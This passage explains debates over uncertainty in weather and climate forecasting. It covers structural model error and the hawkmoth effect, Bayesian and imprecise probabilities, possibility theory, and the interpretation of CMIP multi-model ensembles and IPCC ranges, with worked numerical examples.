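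The example leaves out that the casino's owner could see, after a few hundred rounds, that events rated at 1% happen 4% of the time, and change the odds. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, argue that Frigg and colleagues underrate statistical tools for handling model uncertainty, but accept that Frigg and colleagues' argument points to serious limits in climate science. The example is therefore most relevant to forecasts that cannot be checked repeatedly.

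The long-run results are also less discouraging. After 16 and 32 weeks the two distributions had become similar again, because each was approaching its own long-run distribution and these were nearly the same. Climate is largely a matter of long-run statistics, so model error could do less harm to climate forecasts. Frigg and colleagues answer that this similarity cannot be expected of every system, since similar equations may have very different long-run behaviour.

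### How general is the effect?

The behaviour of one simple equation does not prove that weather and climate models behave the same way. Frigg and colleagues base the general claim on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories intact. Stephen Smale showed in the 1960s that some systems are neither structurally stable nor close to any system that is. Frigg and colleagues call their extension of such results to probability forecasts a plausibility argument, since they know of no rigorous proof. They still want modellers who make quantitative forecasts to show that their models are stable.

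Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reply in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that most of these claims are overstated and that the analogy with the butterfly effect fails at important points. One is that a small error in the starting state has a definite size, but there is no general way to measure the distance between two sets of equations.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) develop the objection in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. A system is structurally unstable if even one kind of arbitrarily small change alters the pattern of its trajectories, although almost all other small changes might be harmless. The definition also doesn't specify how large the resulting errors are or how soon they appear. They add that the planets are predictable even though the solar system is structurally unstable.

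The usual definition of structural stability does not apply to the pond model, because it requires a rule that can be run backwards, and densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the model and the true rule are close just because they agree to within 0.005 after one step. One could add almost any function to the model, multiplied by a small enough number, and pass that test. This weakens the claim that the example is typical. But forecasters can often check only that the one-step error is small, so they could still be misled in this way.

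Nabergall and colleagues agree that structural errors sometimes dominate. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble forecast the landfall very accurately, while the US ensemble forecast that the storm would head out to sea. The city would have drawn opposite conclusions from counting the members of each ensemble. But Nabergall and colleagues object to a general presumption against nonlinear models and want the evidence examined case by case.

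Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that structural error limits forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that both sides accept that structural error can be a problem in some cases and disagree mainly about how many.

In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Dethier (2021) argues that the analogy with chaos cannot show whether model error undermines a forecast. The solar system is chaotic, but its small errors take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so chaos hardly affects a forecast for next century. An error that is large enough from the start can also ruin a forecast without growing. Dethier proposes asking how much a conclusion would change under other assumptions that are reasonably likely given the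 evidence. A thermometer reading of −5 °C is safer evidence of frost than one of −1 °C, because the thermometer would need a larger error to make the conclusion wrong. By this test, the conclusion that the world will warm if emissions continue is much safer than a forecast of the hottest day in one town in 2094.

### Probabilities as judgements

In the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a statement given the evidence. Ensemble output is one piece of that evidence, so a forecaster can use it without claiming that the model is right. The forecaster can widen or shift the distribution to allow for the model's faults, much as EMOS does, but using judgement because the archive of past forecasts and observations is missing.

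Suppose an ensemble of climate models projects a mean warming of 3 °C for a region by 2100, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A town there would need a larger reservoir if the warming exceeded 4 °C, and building one costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, the town should build if the chance of exceeding 4 °C is above 10%. An expert estimates the variance of the errors that all the models share and adds it to the ensemble variance.

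| Expert's standard deviation for shared error | Chance of more than 4 °C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 °C | 8% |
| 1.0 °C | 19% |
| 1.5 °C | 26% |

The town should build if the expert estimates the shared error at 1 °C, but not if the estimate is 0.5 °C. The ensemble cannot show which estimate is right. The Bayesian approach makes this assumption explicit and combines it correctly with the other evidence, but the decision still depends on the expert's judgement, which here cannot be checked against a series of outcomes.

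Parker (2010), in *Whose Probabilities?*, takes a middle position in the debate over turning ensemble results into probabilities for the climate. Parker argues that scientists who publish a probability should hold it as their own degree of belief (ownership) and be able to give good reasons for it (justification). A count of models often fails the ownership requirement. If 5% of models exceed 4 °C but the scientists say the true chance may well be higher, 5% is not their probability. An expert's adjusted figure can meet the ownership requirement but still lack justification if the expert cannot explain why the shared model error should be 1 °C and not 0.5 °C.

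### The case against probability distributions

Katzav, Thompson and colleagues argue in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that climate projections generally fail this kind of test. They distinguish three things a probability may describe: how often something happens, how confident a person is, and how strongly the evidence supports a claim. A precise figure can misrepresent any of them. If five weather runs are all dry at a given hour ten days ahead, a 0% forecast misstates the frequency of rain. It also misstates the forecaster's confidence and the strength of the evidence, since forecasters know that forecasts so far ahead are not fully reliable.

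Katzav and colleagues hold that a probability distribution is justified if repeated tests have shown it to be reliable, or if scientists can use very well-confirmed theory to work out how far the model can be wrong. Weather forecasts can meet the first condition, and forecasts of planetary orbits perhaps the second. Long-term climate projections meet neither, because future conditions may differ from those in which scientists tested the models, and scientists cannot work out from theory how errors in simulating clouds or ocean currents affect the result. Experts know a great deal that is not in the models, but on this view they do not know the full range of possible outcomes, so any single distribution involves arbitrary choices about its limits and shape.

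If scientists still want to publish a distribution, Katzav and colleagues ask for one that reflects the diversity of expert opinion, with a warning that it is unreliable to an unknown extent. They prefer to avoid distributions, and they consider two formal alternatives.

Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead of a single one. If three experts put the shared error in the reservoir example at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C, the chance of more than 4 °C lies between 8% and 26%. A town with a threshold of 5% should build, one with a threshold of 30% should not, and one with a threshold of 10% gets no clear answer unless it adopts another rule, such as acting on the highest probability. Katzav and colleagues see this as an improvement but object that the set may also be too narrow, because it contains only the distributions that somebody has proposed.

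Possibility theory gives each outcome a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully possible. The possibility of a group of outcomes is the highest value in the group, so the numbers do not have to add up to 1. In an example that Katzav and colleagues cite, researchers started from an assessment that sea level was at least 66% likely to rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under high emissions. They treated every value in that range as fully possible, so they did not have to decide whether 0.6 metres was more likely than 0.9, and gave lower degrees of possibility to values outside it, up to the most extreme published estimates.

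This avoids claiming knowledge that nobody has, but it gives a planner less information. If two sea walls protect against floods that are both fully possible, the planner still has to choose which to build first. A Bayesian can object that a planner who declines to build is acting as if the chance of a flood were low, whether or not they state a number. Katzav and colleagues reply that possibility theory has its own rules for decisions, and that convenience is not a scientific reason to keep an inappropriate method. They also suggest using storylines, which are detailed accounts of particular futures that scientists construct without estimating how likely they are.

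The reservoir example suggests that a distribution is useful when the planner would make the same decision under every reasonable estimate of the shared error. If the decision changes with the estimate, a single probability hides that dependence, which is what the planner most needs to know.

### Climate models as a collection

Most climate projections draw on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Researchers call the result an ensemble of opportunity because it consists of whatever models are available. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) describes such ensembles as collections of best guesses, since each centre tries to build the most accurate model it can. Estimating the full uncertainty would require models that are independent of one another and cover the possibilities systematically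 and comprehensively. If 30% of the models project less rain for a region, that figure is the share of best guesses that are drier, not necessarily the probability of less rain.

Climate centres also sample starting states less thoroughly than weather centres do. Each model typically contributes fewer than ten runs, according to Katzav and colleagues. Scientists often describe climate projections as independent of the starting state, but *Initial conditions dependence and initial conditions uncertainty in climate science* (Werndl, 2017) argues that this claim can mean several different things and has received too little scrutiny.

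Many of the models are also related. In CMIP6, the latest completed generation, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the Met Office's atmosphere model, and the Norwegian NorESM2 was developed from the American CESM2. British, French and Canadian models all use versions of the same ocean model, NEMO. Models that share no code may still use the same formulas, data and ideas about which processes matter. In *What does it mean when climate models agree*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) argue that scientists should assess how independent the models are before treating their agreement as evidence.

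Suppose 30 models are equally good, their errors have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance among the models is σ²(1 − r), because an error they all share does not make them differ. The error of their mean has variance σ²[r + (1 − r)/30]. The spread among the models is the same in every row of the next table.

| Correlation of errors | Error of each model (°C) | Spread among models (°C) | Error of the 30-model mean (°C) |
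|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.71 | 2.1 |

A scientist who sees only the models cannot tell which row applies. In weather forecasting, scientists can measure the error of the mean against an archive of outcomes, which would soon make the answer clear. For the climate of 2100, they have to infer the answer from the models' history, how well the models simulate the past, and physical reasoning.

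Agreement still has some value, because independent models would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Smith holds that agreement between different kinds of imperfect model gives comfort but not confidence. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, attributes the problem to the hypotheses rather than the models. He argues that agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses exclude one another. This condition is met when the question is whether a region will become wetter or drier on average, but not when it is which processes contribute to the change, because several can contribute at once.

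### Weights and "hot" models

Since the collection isn't a proper sample, its models need not be weighted equally. Suppose six of ten models are closely related and each give 4 °C of warming, while the other four give 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 °C. The plain average is 3.5 °C. Counting the six related models as one lowers it to 3.0 °C. This weighting corrects for duplication, but someone has to decide how similar two models must be to count as related. Two models may also agree because both are right, and reducing their weight would then discard good evidence.

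Scientists can also give more weight to models that simulate the observed climate well. Weather forecasters can use an archive of past forecasts to check whether a model's skill carries over to new ones. Climate scientists need a physical argument that it does, because a model can match past temperatures through errors that cancel. For example, a model may warm too much in response to greenhouse gases and cool too much in response to aerosols, the small airborne particles that reflect sunlight. If aerosol pollution later falls, the errors no longer cancel.

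CMIP6 made these choices urgent. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) reports that some CMIP6 models had noticeably higher sensitivities than earlier models. Researchers have proposed that stronger amplifying effects from clouds and the treatment of aerosols may explain the increase. Many doubted these "hot" models, though some consider a high sensitivity more consistent with warm climates of the past.

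If 5 of 30 models exceed 4 °C of warming in a region and all five are suspect hot models, the share is 17% with them and zero without them. Neither figure is a good estimate of the probability, because the first gives suspect models full weight and the second treats the outcome as impossible. Deep South Challenge argues for keeping the hot models to study what would happen if the climate sensitivity were very high. For that purpose, the outcome only has to be possible, so it doesn't matter how many models show it.

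### How the IPCC uses model ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, allows for more uncertainty than the spread of model results implies. In its fifth assessment, published in 2013, it judged the range covering 90% of model results for global temperature only "likely" to contain the real outcome, which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. If the probability is 66% and outcomes follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.7 times as large as it would be at 90%, and the chance of an outcome above the top of the range rises from 5% to 17%.

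Later users can easily lose this adjustment. Katzav and colleagues note that researchers who study the effects of climate change usually choose a few model runs to represent the published range, and do not consider outcomes beyond it. A flood study that uses a "low", "medium" and "high" run may therefore omit outcomes that the IPCC gave a probability of up to one third.

The sixth assessment, in 2021, put more weight on other evidence, from the physics of clouds, observed warming and past climates. CMIP6 sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, but the IPCC used this evidence to judge the real value likely to be 2.5 to 4 °C and very likely (at least 90%) to be 2 to 5 °C. For global temperature, it combined the model projections with past warming and this assessed sensitivity, which reduced the influence of the hot models. Local projections are harder to constrain in this way. *The Myopia of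 Imperfect Climate Models*, a 2013 paper, expresses doubt that anyone can yet make trustworthy high-resolution predictions to the end of the century.

Katzav and colleagues object that the IPCC still does not say its distributions are unreliable to an unknown extent. They argue that labels such as "medium confidence" and "high confidence" misleadingly suggest that this extent can be measured. But the IPCC's ranges are expert judgements, and it gives the evidence for them, so they come closer to meeting Parker's requirements than a raw count of models does.

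### When the spread is a lower bound

Scientists often treat the spread of a model collection as a lower bound on uncertainty, because the models omit some possible errors. The range from the lowest to the highest model is a lower bound if every model gives a future that remains plausible given all the evidence, and if all the models are applied to the same question with the same emissions. Adding a missing plausible future could then widen the range but never narrow it.

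The IPCC judged that the CMIP6 sensitivities did not meet the condition, because other evidence made the highest values improbable. The models' range was wider than the range the panel considered very likely. The models' range can also be too wide for a decade's rainfall in one place, if some models have larger natural swings than the real climate.

Even when the range of model results is a lower bound on the uncertainty, the standard deviation may not be, because adding a plausible model near the middle of the collection reduces it without changing the uncertainty. The share of models that exceed a threshold is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of exceeding it. If 17% of the models exceed 4 °C, the real chance may be higher because the models share an error, or lower because several of them are versions of the same hot model.
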